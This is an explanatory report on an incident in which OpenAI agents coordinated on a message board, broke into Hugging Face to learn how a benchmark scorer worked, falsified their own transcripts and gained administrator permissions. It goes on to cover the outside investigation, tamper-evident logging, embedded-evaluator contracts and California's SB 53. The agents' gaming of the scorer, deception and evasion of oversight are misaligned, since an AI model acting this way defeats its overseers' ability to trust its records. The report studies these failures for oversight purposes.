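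These limits left important events unexamined. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving each other messages during training in May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. That alert fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI responded to it. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

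### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The researchers had planned a single visit of two days. They ended up making three visits, totalling six days, and gathered three main kinds of evidence:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the agent's raw chain of thought
- a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

The outside investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not run new tests on the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

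On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for keywords associated with the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address. Because OpenAI selected the transcripts for signs of the attack, they are useful for reconstructing its main steps but not for estimating how common any behaviour was, such as what share of agents joined the attack.

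In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete their data was. On August 3 they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that collecting everything would take substantially longer.

To measure the gap, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and searched the 285 transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind only three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and traced 25%. Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share from 4% to 48%, while 25% of about 300 narrows the range to about 20–30%. Allowing for some missed matches,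 OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%.

OpenAI sent the researchers this result on August 12 and invited them back to examine a more complete set. This time, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for the location of the main message board and provided the 1,196 that mentioned it. Outsiders can see what this simple rule would miss, such as an agent that communicated only somewhere else, much more easily than they could with a long list of keywords.

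The broader set changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. They also realized that a word used throughout the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

Wijk and colleagues' main leverage in getting this data was probably that they would otherwise have published a report saying they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity.

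### Tracing 100 messages

To test the final set, the researchers drew a new random sample of 100 messages from July 7 to July 13, excluding files. An AI agent searched the 1,300 transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each message.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

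These counts come from the text of the report's appendix. A more detailed table there adds up to 101 because it lists seven messages in the middle group, but the error makes little difference to the result.

The search found an agent for 99 of the 100 messages. If $p$ is the true share of messages whose authors are missing from the set, the upper end of the 95% range is the value at which a sample would contain at most one such message only 2.5% of the time:

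$$(1-p)^{100} + 100p(1-p)^{99} = 0.025$$

This gives $p \approx 0.054$, so the agents in the set wrote at least about 94.6% of the messages. The researchers concluded "well over 95%", which is the most likely answer but slightly more than the sample can guarantee. The stricter test required finding the action itself, and its result of 93 out of 100 gives a range of 86% to 97%. That is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that their data captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

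Those ranges account only for sampling error. In addition, most of the matches in the middle group were inferences from context, such as an agent's name. The test also measures the share of messages that are traceable, so it is weak evidence about whether a few particular agents are missing. If someone had removed the transcripts of ten agents that each wrote an average number of messages, and every other message was traceable, the sample would still have contained at most one untraceable message about 80% of the time.

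The test is still good because it compares two separate records of the same events. To hide an agent completely, someone would have had to remove both its transcript and its messages on the board. However, OpenAI supplied both records, and the board was not the agents' only channel. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages agents exchanged through the same piece of software, and agents sometimes also shared files through outside services.

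### Gaps and falsified entries

Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. Some ended early, and others lost recent entries when an agent's computing environment reset. Using a separate method, the researchers estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times, hiding each in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions as a further check. The order of events in the report is therefore mostly reliable, although the estimates are weaker near the start and end of a transcript.

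Falsified entries are a more serious problem. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the record of one or more commands differs from what happened. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had cheated. All the falsifications the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. The researchers looked for subtler cases and found none, but acknowledged that a thorough falsification might be undetectable from the transcript alone.

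They argued that if agents had managed this, some intermediate attempts should have shown up. This is fairly persuasive, especially since the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their chains of thought, where a plan to fake an entry would probably have left traces. But the automated search for falsified entries missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

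Agents could have changed or deleted old messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. According to a talk the company gave in August, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran the board by July 19. The researchers had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. They thought tampering was unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it and every attempt to edit messages that the researchers saw had failed.

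Finally, the researchers relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no sign of redaction, but someone who controls a file can usually remove a passage without leaving a trace.

*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the statement in OpenAI's report that manipulation attempts had not affected the logs that graders and monitors see. The 96 transcripts seem to contradict OpenAI's statement, unless the graders and monitors read a different log. The post also argues that neither report can prove that the transcripts were complete, that nobody changed them, or that they show the commands that actually ran. This is correct, but the post understates how much the tracing test shows about completeness.

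### What a hash-chained log can prove

Hash-chaining could have solved some of these problems. The fingerprints in a hash-chained log come from a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same short code and produces a completely different code if a single character changes. The function computes each fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

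where $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_i$ is the resulting fingerprint. Here is a log with three entries and made-up fingerprints, which are much longer in real systems.

| Entry | Text | Computed from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 Agent starts the task | Entry 1 | 4f2a |
| 2 | 10:05 Agent contacts an outside server | 4f2a and entry 2 | 91c7 |
| 3 | 10:09 Agent submits its answer | 91c7 and entry 3 | d03e |

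Suppose the company sends the last fingerprint, d03e, to an outside party at 10:09. The next day, somebody changes entry 2 to "Agent reads a local file". The new text doesn't produce 91c7, so the fingerprint of entry 3 changes too, and the chain no longer ends in d03e. The outside party can then tell that someone altered the log. If the company had kept the only copy of the fingerprint, whoever changed entry 2 could have hidden the change by recalculating the rest of the chain.

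Now suppose the agent contacts the outside server at 10:05, but the log records "Agent reads a local file" from the start. The system computes the fingerprints from this false text, so every later check succeeds. The checks confirm only that the entry hasn't changed since 10:05. Exposing the false entry would take a second record that the agent can't influence, such as a list of connections kept by separate network equipment.

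A hash chain would not have caught the falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts, because they were already false when the system wrote them. But if OpenAI had sent fingerprints of its transcripts to an outsider throughout July, the researchers could have confirmed that nobody had cut or edited them since, without relying on the company's attestation. Frequent fingerprints of the message board could have shown whether anyone changed old messages before July 20. A chained list of every run that OpenAI started could have revealed missing transcripts, which a chain within a single transcript can't do.

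Nineteen of the agents published cryptographic keys on July 13 and signed 429 messages that day so that other agents could check who had written them. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### An OpenAI model as the analyst

A team of three could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many were millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for each transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all of them.

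The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI provided about \$400,000 worth of computing for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked selected passages by hand. The researchers also ran 12 automated searches over the full set of transcripts, but they did not have time to make much use of the results from three of them, including a search for attempts to evade security checks.

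GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt describes the output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The model also tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk called the model "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short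 leash*.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, and they were not confident they would have noticed. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been useful, although OpenAI might not have wanted its models' raw reasoning on a competitor's servers.

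These problems affect some findings more than others. Quotations that a person read in context are fairly reliable, and so is the rough number of messages, which anyone with the data could recount. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack is less certain because it depends on the model's classifications. Claims that something rarely or never happened are the least reliable, such as the researchers' report that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and that none did. The researchers could easily confirm the cases the model found, but they had no practical way to check for all the cases it might have missed.

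### Redactions and the dispute over independence

The report has a redaction summary statement like the one in METR's pilot, but OpenAI had more influence over the text than the companies in the pilot did. The researchers were free to describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It cut details of how the internal research model was trained and used. The private version had over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the rest.

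OpenAI also commented on several drafts. In response, the researchers made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They did not publish the earlier drafts, so readers can't tell how much these changes softened the report.

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the investigation. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI had dictated the terms, restricted the work to the week of the attack, and given the researchers only a few days of access. It also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who complained that a company can run thousands of agents with "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing".

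In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, who also used to work at OpenAI, rejects intellectual property as an excuse for limiting access. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. But inspectors in those industries usually have legal powers and a legal duty to keep secrets, while METR was at OpenAI by invitation. Her comparison therefore better supports giving someone such powers than expecting a company to volunteer the same access.

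The researchers acknowledged that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own investigation was under way, answering questions openly, and sharing more data when they asked, and they called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

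The investigation improved on OpenAI's public account of why its agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. The researchers found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. This motive is more worrying, and the evidence for it came from transcripts that outsiders would not normally see.

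The objection about scope would remain even if the researchers had had better access to the same week of records. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before both reports came out on August 26, and checking its claims was not part of their task. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt its staff had given the agents, and that the company did not respond when asked about it. The public has only OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May and June. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but it chose those advisers itself.

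## Contracts for evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR and Redwood Research had six days inside OpenAI to study the Hugging Face incident. A few weeks after they published their report, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded assessors, who would work inside the companies and see roughly what employees see. OpenAI announced its first agreements in November 2026. They are more generous than the contract terms it had published a year earlier, but they still give assessors much less access than employees have.

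### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to pledge embedded assessors, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented as a first step toward slowing down AI development. On September 12, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" too.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, and Apollo argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The danger also depends on company procedures that an evaluator can't learn about by querying the model, such as whether monitors cover all of the company's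 agents and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

On September 29 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

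1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and receives their reports

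The accord does not specify how the outside reviews should work. A company could apparently meet its terms by picking its own auditor, deciding what the auditor sees, and sending the results only to its board. The accord creates no legal duty and refers vaguely to possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalizing industry self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

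### The October dispute over publication

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as October 5 both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8 Anthropic seemed to have changed its position with some evaluators.

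Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

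A company with a right of approval can block an unwelcome conclusion, whereas a right to redact only lets it remove the evidence. This difference matters less if the company decides what counts as confidential. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that important trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a company rewards a model during training are valuable to competitors and are also some of the best evidence of whether training encouraged the model to deceive.

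OpenAI's position in October differed from its earlier contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements with evaluators who tested models before release. The evaluators had to submit publications to OpenAI for written approval. The agreements defined confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work, and the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator would therefore have needed permission to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted.

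The companies also feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators. This might well prevent leaks, but it would discourage people from talking, since few engineers would describe a manager's mistake to an outsider with a colleague listening. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule had applied to whole organizations, METR could not have run its pilot at four companies at once. Applying it only to individual evaluators would interfere much less with such work.

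Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers signed. The conditions were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

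The four organizations have different tasks:

- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Apollo is testing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
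- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

The table combines OpenAI's announcement with Apollo's and Transluce's descriptions of their own terms, including those in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

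| Evaluator | Duration | Models and records | Staff it may speak to | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Not announced | One training run: a sample of checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records | No specific rule announced | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research | Four months | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant code, training data and test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
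| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Not announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No specific rule announced | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

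The limit on internal-only models may be the most important restriction in the table. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that everything it publishes will concern released models. Suppose one of OpenAI's tests catches 90% of the deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% of those from a newer internal one. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second, and readers would think the test works well. The 2025 contract excerpts defined a non-public model by its status on the proposed publication date, so under that wording an evaluator could publish once OpenAI had released the model. Transluce has not said whether its own agreement works the same way.

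OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, which gives the committee a source of information other than managers. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions directly to the committee.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on METR's pilot, in which a company could withdraw without the public finding out. OpenAI still faces few consequences for refusing access, other than Transluce making the refusal public.

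METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected run. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not decided what it will cover.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. thezvi mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over \$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire can refuse OpenAI, but its job is still to help debug a training run rather than to check claims about it.

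OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could use it to keep out a known critic. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space.

### Anthropic and Faculty

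Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings.

Anthropic distinguishes between old and new evaluators. If it counts Faculty as new, it could have the right to approve the first report by an embedded evaluator at the company. Anthropic describes this as a temporary step while a relationship develops, but it gave Reuters no date or test for when a firm stops being new. In the meantime, an evaluator that wants full control over its reports would have a reason to be agreeable.

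Faculty's owner, Accenture, also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and help other businesses adopt it. This is a good reason to want Faculty to have full control over what it publishes, though it doesn't mean that Faculty will be lenient with Anthropic.

METR had worked with Anthropic before. In November, METR published a critical assessment of the company's pace of research, which is consistent with the more generous contract terms.

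### Apollo's rule on what employees say

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI. One reason to work on site is to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

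Before publishing what employees tell it, Apollo needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or a way to establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two weeks in October because it was slowing down the company's coding agents. One claim Apollo is supposed to assess is that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. If the engineer is right, a clean monitoring record for October provides very little evidence for this claim, because the monitor was off for part of the month. What Apollo can publish depends on the records it can access and on OpenAI's answer.

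| Records Apollo can reach | OpenAI's response | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Logs show agents working for two weeks with no monitoring | Any | The gap, with the logs as evidence, subject to redaction |
| No usable logs | Attests that the monitor was off | The gap, on OpenAI's word |
| No usable logs | Attests that a second monitor covered the same agents | OpenAI's explanation, but not the engineer's account |
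| No usable logs | Declines to attest | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits Apollo's conclusion about internal use |

The rule protects both OpenAI and Apollo's readers from honest mistakes. An engineer might not know about a second monitor or confuse a test system with the real one. OpenAI would have to investigate before attesting, so its answer should be better evidence than one person's recollection.

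The rule also lets Apollo use a conversation as a lead. If the engineer's remark leads Apollo to the right logs, Apollo can publish what it finds there. The rule therefore suppresses less when Apollo can see more records. Their agreement lets OpenAI withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, and it limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. If October falls outside the agreed period, Apollo will need OpenAI's attestation.

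A refusal in that situation could hide a true and important finding. Apollo could report that it could not reach a conclusion about internal use, but readers would not learn that an engineer had described a two-week gap. It is also unclear how specific Apollo could be about the refusal. Readers would learn far more from "OpenAI declined to attest to whether a monitor ran continuously in October" than from "OpenAI declined one attestation."

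Even a specific refusal is hard to interpret without knowing how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose Apollo thinks the engineer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that OpenAI declines 80% of requests when an unflattering statement is true and 20% when it is false. A refusal then raises the probability that the engineer is right from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

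But if OpenAI's lawyers decline 90% of all requests regardless of the facts, the probability stays at 50%. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI granted.

The rule may also expose the people who speak to Apollo. To get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only four people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned it. Apollo must also keep a record of formal conversations and work on OpenAI's equipment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). These records could help settle later disputes about what someone said, but they might also discourage employees from sharing bad news.

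If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches an Apollo researcher, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things assessors learn informally. These procedures work well for routine technical questions but poorly for an employee who wants to report misconduct by a superior.

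### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI employees had a recent reason to be careful about talking to evaluators. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

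OpenAI gave its reasons in an October 9 statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described publicly, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

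Korbak, Wang and Balesni had given their own account the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other groups. They denied leaking a story to The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

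Wang's case did not involve evaluators. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said the company didn't specify what he had said or when, and that "nothing was put in writing". He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers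 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

An outsider cannot tell who is right. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear when the researchers acted, and a dated copy of OpenAI's policy could largely settle that. Korbak's messages to METR would also help. METR presumably has its own copies, so neither side could easily misrepresent them, but they may contain information that METR has promised to keep secret. OpenAI alleges an additional breach but has not said what it was, so outsiders could not use these records to check that claim. Both OpenAI and the researchers have an interest in how people see the dismissals.

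The dismissals could discourage employees from speaking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct, because people who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI's lists of approved staff partly do this. An engineer on Apollo's list knows that talking to Apollo is allowed, but probably not how much it is safe to say.

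### Do the pilots keep the promise?

The evaluators' access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Balesni said that in his last week at the company, evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public, and that nobody could tell him why.

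thezvi raised a different objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could do excellent work on the largest training run without learning how staff had responded to a safety alert, such as the one in June about the agents' message board. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what it covers.

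In OpenAI's defense, no law forced it to do any of this. Despite his criticisms, thezvi was glad that it had chosen credible partners for useful investigations. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were reasonable, and good if they led to broader ones. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's agreement gives some support to that expectation, since the two sides intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

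Employee-like access is also a somewhat misleading standard, because employees see a lot but can publish almost nothing, and an assessor's job is to publish. A company has good reason to be more careful about showing its Slack messages to someone who will write a public report, and its staff have a legitimate interest in keeping their conversations private. These concerns justify some restrictions, such as limiting searches to relevant channels, but they don't justify promising employee-like access and then not providing it.

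The pilots are still a sound first step if later contracts expand them. Assessors can now describe the restrictions on them, which the 2025 terms would have kept confidential, so outsiders can see whether the next round is better. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement, warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on the company's decisions.

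Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly about its access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Apollo had gone public while the two sides were still talking.

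Chen and Meinke may have been describing different things. OpenAI's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages, so Chen could be right about the first while Meinke worried that there would be little beyond it. According to Infobae, neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. A published list of requests and answers, like the one Transluce plans, would make such disputes much easier to judge.

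If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo will be unable to assess much of what it set out to. Records from one training run could reveal whether the rewards encouraged that model to subvert its controls, but showing that OpenAI's models have never attempted this during internal use would require records of how staff used many models over many months. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result. Apollo's contract at least allows it to publish that result and explain what was missing.

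## California's frontier AI law and the proposals that would go further

OpenAI could decide how much Apollo saw because no law required it to give Apollo access. But since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to publish some safety documents and send others to the state confidentially.

SB 53 does not require companies to let outsiders check these documents against internal records. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

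### Who the law covers

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the law's full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The total includes later training, so a model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations and refined with another $3 \times 10^{25}$ would qualify. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model.

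Many of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd way to identify the companies that matter most, because a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and built a very capable model, but had not yet sold anything, would not count as large.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a model crosses the computing threshold, because developers often keep secret how much computing they used. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, considering, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

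### What developers must publish and report

| Information | Who must provide it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least yearly; publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Release report | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments and the results | The public | By the time outsiders can use the model |
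| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk |
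| Protected reports of danger or lawbreaking | Safety staff, if they choose | The attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can act | Any time |

The safety framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. The company chooses its own approach, so it could satisfy the law with a framework that gives outside evaluators almost no role. Once it publishes the framework, however, it must follow it.

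A system card can serve as the release report. Large developers must say in it how much outside evaluators took part, so readers can see whether anyone outside the company tested the model. But a model that only the company's staff use does not need a release report, however powerful it is. Anthropic's "Model 2", for example, would not have needed one while the company kept it internal.

The state is supposed to learn about such models from summaries of the risks from their internal use. Staff at the Office of Emergency Services may read the summaries only if they need to know the contents, and journalists cannot obtain them through a public records request. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, question the people who wrote it, or test the model, so the office would probably never find out if a summary left out the most worrying result.

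Starting in 2027, the office must also send the governor and the legislature an annual report that combines and anonymizes information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the report may have to be quite vague to avoid identifying the companies involved.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

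In METR's pilot, by contrast, companies could have details removed from the public report without any note in the text. Keeping the original also lets a court, or anyone else with the power to demand it, check years later whether a cut was justified.

The five-year rule covers only the documents themselves, not the test logs, transcripts and staff messages that would show whether a document was accurate. A company could publish an unredacted release report stating that a model had passed a test, then delete the test results the next day without breaking this rule.

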